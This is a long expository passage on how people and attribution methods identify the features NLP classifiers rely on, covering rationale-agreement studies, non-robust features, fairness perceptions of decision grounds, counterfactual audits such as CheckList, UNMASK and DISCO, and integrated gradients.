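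Accountability depends on people accepting a feature as grounds for a decision, and that acceptance also makes the feature an intended one. Some studies ask about acceptance directly. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) asked people which attributes of a defendant are morally acceptable grounds for a rule that predicts crime. Research on language models more often measures which features people use, because it is easy to ask them which words led them to a label. Prasad and colleagues' alignment measure mixed use with prediction.

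### Do people mark the same words?

A rationale is the part of an input that somebody marks as the reason for a label. Researchers compare models' rationales with people's, and some developers train models on people's rationales. Both practices assume that people would mark roughly the same words. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, tested this assumption with Black, Latino and white crowd workers, dividing each group into people under 36 and people over 37.

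Of 929 annotators, 744 remained after exclusions. Most of those excluded had given an age or ethnicity that didn't match their recruitment record. Many people recruited as Latino described themselves as white. This need not be a mistake, since people can identify as both.

Each annotator read about ten texts, chose a label for each and marked the words that supported it. The texts were sentences from customer reviews, sentences from film reviews, and common-sense questions with several possible answers. One person from each group annotated each text. The researchers compared rationales only where all six people had chosen the same label, which left 209 of the 480 sentences from customer reviews, 152 of the 263 from film reviews and 161 of the 500 questions.

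They measured agreement with an $F_1$ score. If $P$ is the share of the first person's marked words that the second also marked, and $R$ is the share of the second person's words that the first also marked, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose one person marks only "awesome" in "We were helped by two awesome ladies" and another marks "two awesome ladies". Then $P$ is 1, $R$ is 1/3 and the score is 0.5.

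Agreement between groups ranged from 0.60 to 0.67 on customer reviews, 0.52 to 0.64 on film reviews and 0.41 to 0.52 on the common-sense questions. One of these questions is where you would find people standing in a line outside. Everyone might answer "bus depot", but some would mark "people standing" and others "a line outside".

Young Black annotators agreed least with the other groups, especially on reviews, but the differences were small. When the researchers compared each group with randomly chosen members of the others, average scores ranged from 0.54 for young Black annotators to 0.58 for both white groups. Each text had only one annotator from each group, so the study can't show how much two members of the same group would disagree. Much of the disagreement may be between individuals.

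The researchers then fine-tuned 16 models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and took the words with the highest attribution scores as each model's rationale. They calculated the scores with attention rollout, which combines the weights that link words to each other across the model's layers, and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network to the input words. With LRP, agreement between models and people averaged 0.29, well below the agreement between people.

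On reviews, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except for white annotators on film reviews. The common-sense questions showed no large differences between groups. A model that matched a group's labels well did not necessarily match that group's rationales well.

Larger models were generally more accurate, so their rationales might also be closer to people's. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and agreement with people's rationales.

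| Texts | Attention rollout | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | -0.4 | -0.3 |
| Film reviews | -0.3 | 0.0 |
| Common-sense questions | -0.4 | 0.5 |

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues report a negative correlation overall, and four of the six figures support this. But the two methods give opposite results on the common-sense questions, so the finding depends partly on the method used to extract a rationale. Each figure also pools six groups' scores for the same 16 models, so its 96 data points are far from independent. The study covers only fine-tuned models that do not generate text, so it is weak evidence about today's large language models.

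The researchers measured whether the models' rationales were plausible to people, but did not test whether the rationales were faithful to the models. A low score may therefore mean that a model uses words people don't expect, or that the attribution method misidentifies the words the model uses.

If people who agree on a label still mark different words as the reason for it, use cannot supply a single standard. This is less of a problem when people judge whether a rationale is acceptable, because somebody who marked "people standing" would probably also accept "a line outside". But developers who collect rationales from whoever is available may build in one group's habits and count other people's good reasons as errors.

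### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

People may also fail to expect a feature because they cannot perceive it. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier get it wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the alterations often exploit real patterns in the data, although many researchers had treated the resulting errors as meaningless flaws.

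They treat a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, with a label $y$ of either 1 or -1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made the worst small change $\delta$ to the input:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

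A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but small changes can reverse the correlation.

To show that such features exist, they took a picture of, say, a dog and chose another class, "cat". They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled the picture "cat", then stored it with that label. Doing this to every picture produced a training set that looked mislabelled to people. A new classifier trained on this set still did well on unaltered pictures. When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the visible content gave almost no information about the labels, so the classifier must have learned from patterns that people can't see.

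Standard training rewards any predictive feature, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore conclude that developers cannot make explanations both meaningful to people and faithful to the model without changing how they train it.

Other researchers dispute how real these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on images that contained only non-robust features. They used four training methods, three of which learn from images without labels, and divided each model's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with normal images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.31, compared with 0.79 for robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had reported a score of 0.82 for non-robust features, but only with ordinary labelled training. Li and colleagues therefore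 see non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. That weakens the claim that the features capture something about dogs and cats, though a feature can predict labels without being useful under every training method.

Not all adversarial examples are of this kind. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that exploit a blind spot in one particular model, and no feature of the data, "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are entangled with visible ones from those that are only artifacts of the dataset. Such an artifact would be a shortcut in the usual sense.

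All these experiments use images, and only part of the argument applies to text. A pixel can change by an amount too small to see, but anyone comparing two sentences can see a changed word, which often changes the meaning too. Text also contains patterns that people overlook across thousands of examples, such as the link in SNLI between the words "for" and "to" and the neutral label. But that link came from the habits of crowd workers. So a pattern that people missed may be a discovery or a shortcut, and its accuracy on similar data does not show which.

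### Rules that people can read but not explain

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate two complaints that critics of algorithms often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them. It is nonintuitive if people can read a rule but cannot make sense of why it holds. For example, one company found that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer. A rule based on that finding is easy to understand, but it is unclear why it should work.

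Explaining a model can show what rule it uses, but people must still judge whether the rule is justified, and they usually rely on intuition. This works in obvious cases. When one model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, doctors could see that something was wrong. Asthma patients had done better because they came to hospital earlier and were treated faster. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had linked skin cancer, rather than asthma, to a lower risk of death. Doctors could not simply have dismissed the link as an artifact, but they would have had no explanation to support it either.

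A plausible story is also weak evidence. In a well-known example, a program relied on snow in the picture to tell wolves from huskies. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal was in the snow. They suspect that the reverse story would have sounded just as plausible.

A regulator could allow strange rules unless they are clearly wrong, or reject them unless they make sense. Selbst and Barocas argue that rejecting all strange rules would lose true findings, since much of the value of machine learning lies in patterns people would not have guessed. Some of those findings could reduce discrimination. They imagine a lender whose engineers cannot explain why social media data predicts default, but find in tests that including it makes the model less unfavourable to Black applicants. A regulator that strictly required intuitive features would forbid the fairer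 model.

People can also find bad rules intuitive, because they readily believe patterns that fit what they already think. Suppose a manager believes that mothers are less committed to their work, and a classifier marks down applicants whose CVs mention a parents' association. He may find this rule natural enough to use himself, to expect from a model, and to accept as grounds for a decision. So his acceptance is not enough to make a feature legitimate, and the applicants' view has to count as well.

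### Putting the grounds in writing

One response is to replace private intuition with a written list of permitted grounds, which people can debate before anyone is refused. American regulators have moved in this direction. Selbst and Barocas cite a Federal Reserve bulletin advising lenders to use features with a "nexus" to creditworthiness, though someone still has to judge what counts as a nexus.

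Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, show how much people might agree on such a list. They surveyed 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit crimes. The respondents rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information in bail decisions. The table gives the results for the 196 respondents from Amazon's crowd-work site. The other 380, who were more representative of the population, ranked the kinds of information similarly but agreed less with one another.

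| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
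| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Of the ten kinds of information, only two had nearly everyone's approval, and a majority thought five were unfair. None of those five directly records race or sex, so a ban on using protected characteristics would not cover them. In a pilot survey, the most common reason people gave for their answers was whether the information was relevant, which appeared in 74% of responses. Whether it caused the outcome and whether it could be assessed reliably each appeared in more than 40%. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review that found six studies of this question, identifies the same three considerations as the most important.

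Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked about eight properties of each feature, including whether it is private, whether people can choose to change it and whether using it would create a vicious cycle. A simple statistical model used these answers to predict whether a person would call the feature fair. It was right 88% of the time for the crowd workers, compared with about 57% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers infer that people reason similarly about fairness and disagree mainly about the facts, which further research might settle.

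That may be too hopeful, because somebody who dislikes a feature may call it irrelevant for that reason. The researchers found that asking about fairness in the same survey hardly changed how people as a whole rated the properties, but some individuals may still have given motivated answers.

A causal account of the task is not clearly more objective than a list, because people disagreed most about the properties that involve cause and effect. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, agreement on these properties was below 0.5 for all ten features. Causal relations can also be as strange as correlations, and a cause need not be an acceptable ground for a decision. Even if living in a dangerous neighbourhood makes people more likely to offend, a defendant could object to being kept in jail because of her address.

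The explicit contract that Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe is more flexible, since it can specify what a model may use, for whom and in which situations. They suggest the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI as a source of contracts, and note that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer. To protect people like Nora, however, a contract would still have to list acceptable grounds.

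A list is also harder to apply to text than to a form with ten entries. A benefits office can leave an entry on a form out of its data, but a classifier that reads whole letters receives the charity's phrase along with everything else. The list therefore has to describe what a text means, such as "the applicant cannot cook without help", and somebody has to check that the model relies on it.

### A dialect and a blanket

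Suppose a website trains a classifier to remove toxic comments, and some comments are in African American English, where "he be working late" means that he regularly works late. Annotators who don't know the dialect may label too many of these comments toxic, and the classifier will learn to treat the dialect as evidence of toxicity. The annotators might also mark the dialect words as their rationale, so anyone who compared the classifier's rationales with theirs would conclude that it was right for the right reasons.

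A written list of acceptable reasons for removing a comment works better here. It could include threats and insults but exclude the writer's dialect. The classifier must still consider dialect when interpreting a comment, because a word can be an insult in one dialect and friendly in another. People who speak the dialect need to help write the list and label the comments, since others may not know which words are friendly.

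A causal account can express the same distinction. If a translation into another dialect keeps the meaning, the classifier's output should stay the same. Whether a translation keeps the meaning is easier to settle than what causes crime, because it mostly requires people who know both dialects. But the account must be about whether a comment is toxic, not how it is labeled in the data, because when annotators are prejudiced, dialect is a cause of the label.

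The second case is a true pattern that nobody can explain. Suppose a classifier uses nurses' notes to predict which patients will develop a serious infection. The word "blanket" raises the predicted risk, and the pattern holds in new patients at several hospitals. Doctors can think of two explanations but have evidence for neither. Patients may ask for blankets because they feel cold before other symptoms appear, or the wards with the sickest patients may use a standard form that contains the word.

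A list of recognised symptoms would exclude "blanket" and might miss an early sign of infection. A rule that admits only causes would also exclude the word, since writing it in a note does not cause an infection, but the same rule might exclude a recorded fever. People judging by intuition would probably favour the explanation about feeling cold, which sounds sensible but may be false.

Selbst and Barocas would ask for documentation that shows others why the developers kept the word, what alternatives they tried and what drawbacks those would have had. They admit that some models will remain hard to judge even then. Here the hospital could at least check whether the pattern holds on wards that do not use the form.

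Until somebody finds the explanation, a contract could allow the hospital to use the word for some decisions and not others. If "blanket" only prompts a nurse to examine a patient again, a mistake wastes a few minutes. If the hospital sends a patient home because the word is absent, it could repeat the mistake that the asthma model could have led to, because patients without the word may have done well only because of the care they received. And if an insurer used the word to refuse cover, the patient would be in Nora's position, with a reason she could read but not answer.

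## Auditing by changing the input

A benefits office can have a good list of acceptable grounds for its decisions and still not know whether its classifier follows the list. The most direct check is to change one feature of a letter, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. An auditor can do this without looking inside the model, as long as she can submit texts and read the results.

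### Why counting is not enough

A correlation in the training data does not show that a model relies on it, and neither does a count of the model's answers. Suppose an NLI model answers "contradiction" for half of the hypotheses that contain "not" and a quarter of the others. It may be relying on the word, but if those are the true rates of contradiction, a model that understood both sentences perfectly would produce the same figures.

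A counterfactual edit can test whether a model follows the meaning of a hypothesis or depends on the word "not". If the edit removes "not" but keeps the contradiction, a model that follows the meaning should answer as before, while one that depends on the word should become less sure.

Take a feature that often occurs with a label $y$, and $n$ texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that contain it. An editor writes a version $x'_j$ of each text that lacks the feature but keeps the meaning, so the correct label stays the same. The effect of the feature is the average change in the probability that the model gives to $y$:

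$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\,p_\theta(y \mid x'_j) - p_\theta(y \mid x_j)\,\big]$$

A negative effect means that the feature was raising the model's probability of $y$. Here are three invented reviews, with the probability of "positive" before and after an editor deletes the rating.

| Review | With the rating | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cast is wonderful and the plot never drags. 8/10" | 0.98 | 0.94 | -0.04 |
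| "Slow to start, but I cried at the end and would see it again. 7/10" | 0.95 | 0.58 | -0.37 |
| "Not the disaster I expected. I laughed all the way through. 8/10" | 0.93 | 0.44 | -0.49 |

The average is -0.30, a drop of 30 percentage points. Only the last review changes its label, so an auditor who counted changed labels would miss the second review's large drop.

Three reviews are too few to conclude much. The changes have a standard deviation of 0.23, so the standard error of their average is $0.23/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.13$, and the average is about 2.2 standard errors from zero. If ratings had no effect, a sample this small would still produce an average at least that many standard errors from zero about 16% of the time. Thirty reviews with the same average and spread would leave little doubt that ratings have an effect.

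### Contrast sets and CheckList

Some edits to an input should change the answer, and others should not. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) mostly uses edits that change the correct label. Experts, often the dataset's creators, made small changes to test examples. Most of the wording survives such an edit, so a shortcut in the original usually remains but now leads to the wrong answer. The edited versions of an example form its contrast set, and a model is consistent on that set only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly.

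The researchers rewrote 488 IMDB film reviews. One complained that a film with plenty of jokes failed to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the jokes are hilarious and the connection is deep. BERT was right on 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edited reviews were not noticeably harder to read. If both of BERT's accuracies come from the same reviews, it got both versions wrong in almost no pairs, so in nearly every failed pair it gave the favourable and unfavourable versions the same label.

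That shows that BERT missed the change of opinion, but not what it relied on instead. To test a particular suspect, an auditor can change the suspect and keep the label. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, included edits of this sort in CheckList, a method they adapted from software testing. It has three kinds of test:

- Minimum functionality tests are simple sentences with an obvious answer, such as "The food is not poor."
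- Invariance tests are edits that should leave the prediction as it was.
- Directional tests are edits that should not push the prediction the wrong way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the tweet more positive.

In an invariance test in late 2019, researchers swapped the place names in tweets to airlines, so that a customer who wanted JetBlue to be the first to fly to Cuba now wanted it to fly to Canada. Google's commercial sentiment service at the time changed its prediction for 20.8% of the tweets, not counting changes in probability of 0.1 or less.

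This kind of failure rate can be high even when the average effect is small. If "Cuba" makes some tweets look more positive and others more negative, the changes may cancel out in the average but still count as failures.

### How UNMASK automates the audit

Both of these methods need people to think of the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to hand most of that work to language models. Applied to MNLI, it works as follows:

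1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that nobody should need in order to do the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. One such test is whether more than half of the words in the shorter sentence also appear in the other. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that doesn't. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172.
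3. A program runs every pattern on the 5,000 pairs and looks for associations with a label in 70% of them, then tests the associations again on the other 30%. A pattern survives only if the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present, in both parts, and if the association is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The program ranks the survivors by the strength of the association, how much of the label's data they cover and how often they predict the label correctly, and keeps ten.
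4. A screen looks at training pairs where the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one, such as hypotheses with "not" that do not contradict the premise. If the model predicts the associated label more often there than where the pattern is absent, the pattern goes forward.
5. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the pattern and keep the label. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the edited pair without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
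6. The program computes the effect. It confirms a pattern if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level.

The premise of one edited pair is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. The original hypothesis denied this with "neither", "nor" and "no one". GPT-4o rewrote the hypothesis to state that the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown", and the pair is still a contradiction.

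All ten patterns passed the screen in step 4 for both BERT and RoBERTa, but when Ravuru and Srivastava later tested the edits, they could not confirm four of the patterns for RoBERTa. This is a reason to be careful with evidence from unedited examples, even ones chosen to contradict the cue. Hypotheses with "not" may resemble contradictions in other ways too.

### What the audit found

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each model. The table shows the effects for BERT in percentage points.

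| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Effect | Edited pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | -15.0 | 106 | Both |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words are shared | Entailment | 3.18 | -13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Over 40% of all the different words in the pair are shared | Entailment | 3.08 | -11.4 | 141 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | -11.1 | 93 | Both |
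| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | -8.6 | 152 | Both |
| A negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | -7.9 | 421 | Both |
| An absolute word in each sentence, only one of them negative | Contradiction | 8.05 | -10.1 | 47 | BERT only |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | -6.8 | 78 | BERT only |
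| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | -6.7 | 75 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | -7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The method can rediscover known shortcuts, since its list includes word overlap and negation, which researchers had found by hand in 2018 and 2019. The strength of a correlation was a poor guide to its effect. The three overlap patterns have some of the lowest odds ratios and the largest effects.

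Ravuru and Srivastava treat the last pattern as proof that a model need not use even a very strong correlation. The general point is right, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Its measured effect was larger than two of the effects they confirmed, and with only 27 edited pairs, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The pattern is also almost a special case of the one with an absolute word in each sentence, which BERT did rely on. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence. For pairs with "there is" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis, the same 78 edits lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by several points and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged.

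On CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people labelled toxic or harmless, UNMASK again chose ten patterns and confirmed all of them for both models. Six were lists of words that included the names of religious, racial or sexual groups. Removing such words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, 67 points, but many people would accept an insult as a reason to call a comment toxic, so relying on insults is not obviously a shortcut.

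The audit confirmed none of the sentiment patterns it tested, all of which were lists of words like "terrible" and "superb". The average change was 0.3 points for the five patterns on SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews, and 0.7 points for the eight on IMDB. The changes were probably small because the edits only reworded the opinion, and BERT still recognised it. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct result, since such words express the opinion that the model is meant to detect. They tested only one BERT model per dataset, so this is a small check.

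They also ran the proposal and statistics stages on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, without testing any model. When a prompt involved personal information, an answer with a refusal phrase had 161 times the odds of being the preferred one. People often want a refusal to such prompts, so this pattern is hardly an accident of the data.

### Retraining on what the audit found

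A developer can also run the Python tests on the training data to group the examples by label and by whether a pattern is present. These groups can then be used to retrain the model to try to reduce its reliance on the pattern.

The largest improvement on HANS came from a method that pairs the main model with a weak one that is given only the suspected shortcuts. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained 4.1 points. But BERT's decisions were still far from faithful. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 55% where word overlap misleads, with large differences between runs, but was still only 19% where the subsequence rule misleads and 35% where the constituent rule does.

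For CivilComments, the most successful method was last-layer retraining, which adjusts only the final step from the model's internal representation to a label. Ravuru and Srivastava measured worst-group accuracy over 16 groups: the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each of eight identities. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa, while BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with the same kind of retraining, but it needed people to label which identities each comment mentioned. UNMASK matched that result without demographic labels in training, although measuring worst-group accuracy still required them.

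The method of finding patterns affected the result. When the researchers instead used the ten single words most associated with toxicity and kept the retraining the same, BERT reached 64.8%. All ten words were insults, and none named a group. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female".

There is less evidence that confirming the patterns with edits improved the repair. One of the ten patterns, based on interjections, had no significant effect on BERT by itself. Leaving it out raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

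### DISCO: keep the phrase and change the rest

*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) reverses the experiment by keeping a phrase fixed and changing its context. The program searches for rules that link a phrase to a label across a whole dataset. It collects phrases that occur often in the training data and keeps those that are associated with a particular prediction by the model. Then it places each phrase in other contexts, taken from texts where the model was nearly undecided. If the model gives the label an average probability above 0.7 in these contexts, the phrase becomes a rule.

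One rule for a BERT model trained on film reviews was that the phrase "because he's" means negative, which nobody would accept as a reason.

Removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for the model's answer, while adding it to a neutral text tests whether it is sufficient. These tests can give different results. The earlier classifier uses a review's rating if there is one and the prose otherwise. Deleting "8/10" from a glowing review doesn't change the label, even though the rating alone had decided it, because the classifier then uses the prose and gives the same answer. Adding "8/10" to a neutral review, or changing the 8 to a 2 in the glowing one, would reveal the rule.

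To measure how many shortcuts DISCO catches, the researchers planted nonsense phrases such as "february every hurricane august" in the training texts, eight for each dataset. They varied how many texts contained a phrase (20% or 80%) and how often the phrase appeared with its intended label (60% or 90%). The table shows the share of planted phrases that DISCO found. MultiRC contains questions about a passage, and CLIMATE-FEVER contains claims about climate change paired with documents.

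| Dataset | 90% same label, in 80% of texts | 90% same label, in 20% of texts | 60% same label, in 80% of texts | 60% same label, in 20% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| SST-2 | 62% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| MultiRC | 100% | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 100% | 62% | 38% | 38% |

DISCO found every phrase on three of the four datasets when the phrases were common and reliable, and far fewer when they were weakly linked to a label. It may have missed some phrases because the models never learned them, since a cue that is right 60% of the time does little to improve predictions. It is also unclear how much the models relied on the phrases they did learn, because the abstract reports that the planted shortcuts reduced performance by 18.8%, while the results section describes the effect on test performance as minimal.

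The new contexts are often ungrammatical. One begins "while because he's laughing at the movie". A model's response to such a sentence may reveal little about how it handles ordinary reviews. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the contexts to neutral ones from the training data may distort the test.

Their program does not try to separate good rules from bad ones. Four machine learning developers judged which rules were wrong reasons. They agreed completely about the rules for MultiRC, but no more than chance would predict about those of one model trained on SST-2. One of those rules treated "n't" as a sign of a negative review.

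### When an edit changes more than it should

An edit is informative only if it leaves the correct label unchanged. A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits that UNMASK had accepted and found that 94 preserved the label, 45 of 50 for NLI and 49 of 50 for CivilComments. The NLI failures were subtle, such as replacing "never" with "rarely". A model that becomes less confident of a contradiction after that change is responding correctly, but the audit counts the drop as reliance on a shortcut.

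A few bad edits can matter when the effect is small. If 10% of the edits weaken the contradiction, and a model correctly lowers its probability by 60 points each time, the average effect is -6 points even if the pattern has no influence on the model. The smallest effects that UNMASK confirmed for BERT were just under -7 points. Bad edits probably do not explain all of those, since RoBERTa was tested on the same edits and in one case its probability hardly changed.

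Edits can also remove several features at once. The changes to the Nepal pair removed four of UNMASK's ten patterns, and each of the four gets credit for the whole drop in probability. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the effect as an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. In CivilComments, the drop for BERT was 24 points when edits removed interjections along with other patterns, but the effect was not statistically significant when they removed only interjections.

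The same edit shows how a measurement can be too low. "Cannot" and "unknown" are also negations, but neither was on the program's list of negation words. A model that treats any negation as a sign of contradiction would keep its answer, and the audit would record little or no effect. The instructions to GPT-4o forbade substituting synonyms, but the Python test could not detect this substitution.

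Changing a feature while mostly preserving the meaning is therefore difficult, and for some features impossible. Removing every word that two sentences share, for example, requires rewriting much of the pair. Deleting a fixed phrase, such as the charity's opening line, is much easier because it leaves every statement about the applicant's needs intact.

### What nobody thought to test

None of the ten IMDB patterns that UNMASK tested involved a numeric rating, the best-known suspected shortcut. The audit covered only words like "terrible" and "superb", so its clean result for sentiment doesn't show whether BERT relied on ratings. Ross and colleagues had found that RoBERTa-large, trained on the same collection, did rely on them, but BERT may or may not do the same.

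Testers find more faults when they have a list of abilities to check. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with experience in language processing to spend two hours testing a BERT model trained to recognise duplicate questions. Those who worked without help found an average of 2.2 serious faults. Those who had a list of abilities to consider, such as handling negation and names, found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating examples found 6.2. A team at Microsoft that had already tested its own sentiment service extensively found new faults in a session of about five hours.

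A language model can propose more candidate patterns than a person, but it also misses some. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, eight of the top ten patterns were similar to the originals. The new list lacked two patterns that combined a word in the premise with a word in the hypothesis. UNMASK also has to express each pattern as a test in code, which rules out shortcuts based on topic or style. In its published experiments, DISCO finds only unbroken phrases. Either method might catch the charity's opening line in the benefits letters, but both would probably miss the charity's tone if the classifier had learned to recognise it.

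Even a thorough test of one possible shortcut does not rule out others. Suppose an auditor deletes a phrase from 300 randomly chosen letters that contain it, and no decision changes. If the deletion changed 1% of such decisions, she would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no change, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. She can therefore be fairly sure that this deletion rarely matters, but she still does not know whether deleting other phrases would change decisions, or how the system would treat letters from a charity that has not yet written to the office.

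Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because they can reveal that a model is wrong near a test example but can't confirm that it is correct there. The same applies to CheckList. The commercial sentiment services that Ribeiro and colleagues tested all correctly treated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. The researchers concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

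## Auditing with attribution scores and internal components

An auditor who edits texts can test only the features she already suspects. Attribution scores can remove this limit only if the words with the highest scores are the ones the model relies on. Every word of an input gets a score, so if "7/10" scores highest in a film review, she can investigate it even if she hadn't thought of it before.

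### Integrated gradients

Prasad and colleagues compared models with people using integrated gradients, a method introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method is based on the idea that people assign blame by comparison. Measuring how much a word contributed means asking what the output would have been without it, so the method needs a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. For pictures this is often a black image, and for text it can be word vectors filled with zeros.

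Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to a label, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. The method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$. At each point it takes the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes. The score for part $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

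In practice, a program averages the gradient over 20 to 300 points on the line. A language model represents each word by several hundred numbers, and the word's score is the sum of those numbers' scores.

Take an invented classifier that looks for only two items in a review, the word "moving" ($x_1$) and the rating "8/10" ($x_2$). Each variable is 1 if the item is present and 0 if not, and the probability of "positive" is

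$$F(x) = 0.2 + 0.1x_1 + 0.6x_2$$

The gradient is 0.1 for "moving" and 0.6 for the rating at every point on the line. With a baseline that has neither item, the scores for a review with both are therefore 0.1 for "moving" and 0.6 for the rating. They add up to 0.7, the difference between the output for the review (0.9) and for the baseline (0.2). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it also holds for neural networks. In a linear model like this one, deleting an item also lowers the output by exactly that item's score.

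Integrated gradients uses gradients along a whole line because neural networks are not linear. Suppose an output equals $x$ from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient at that point attributes none of the output to $x$, although the output rose from 0 to 1. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by the length of the line and attributes $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ to $x$.

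Attribution scores can still disagree with the effects of editing an input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero for both and an input of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the two numbers could change, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". The first result is awkward for an auditor because $x_2$ scores zero even though the model relies on it, as setting $x_2$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

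An input can also get a nonzero attribution score when it doesn't affect the model's answer. Vandenburgh's model, which computes $z = x + 0.3xy$, gives the same answer whether $y$ is 0 or 1. But when $x$ and $y$ are both 1, integrated gradients on $z$ gives $y$ a score of 0.15.

An attribution score also does not show how words combine, or whether anyone would accept them as reasons. It can suggest which word to test, but the auditor still has to edit that word and check whether the decision changes.

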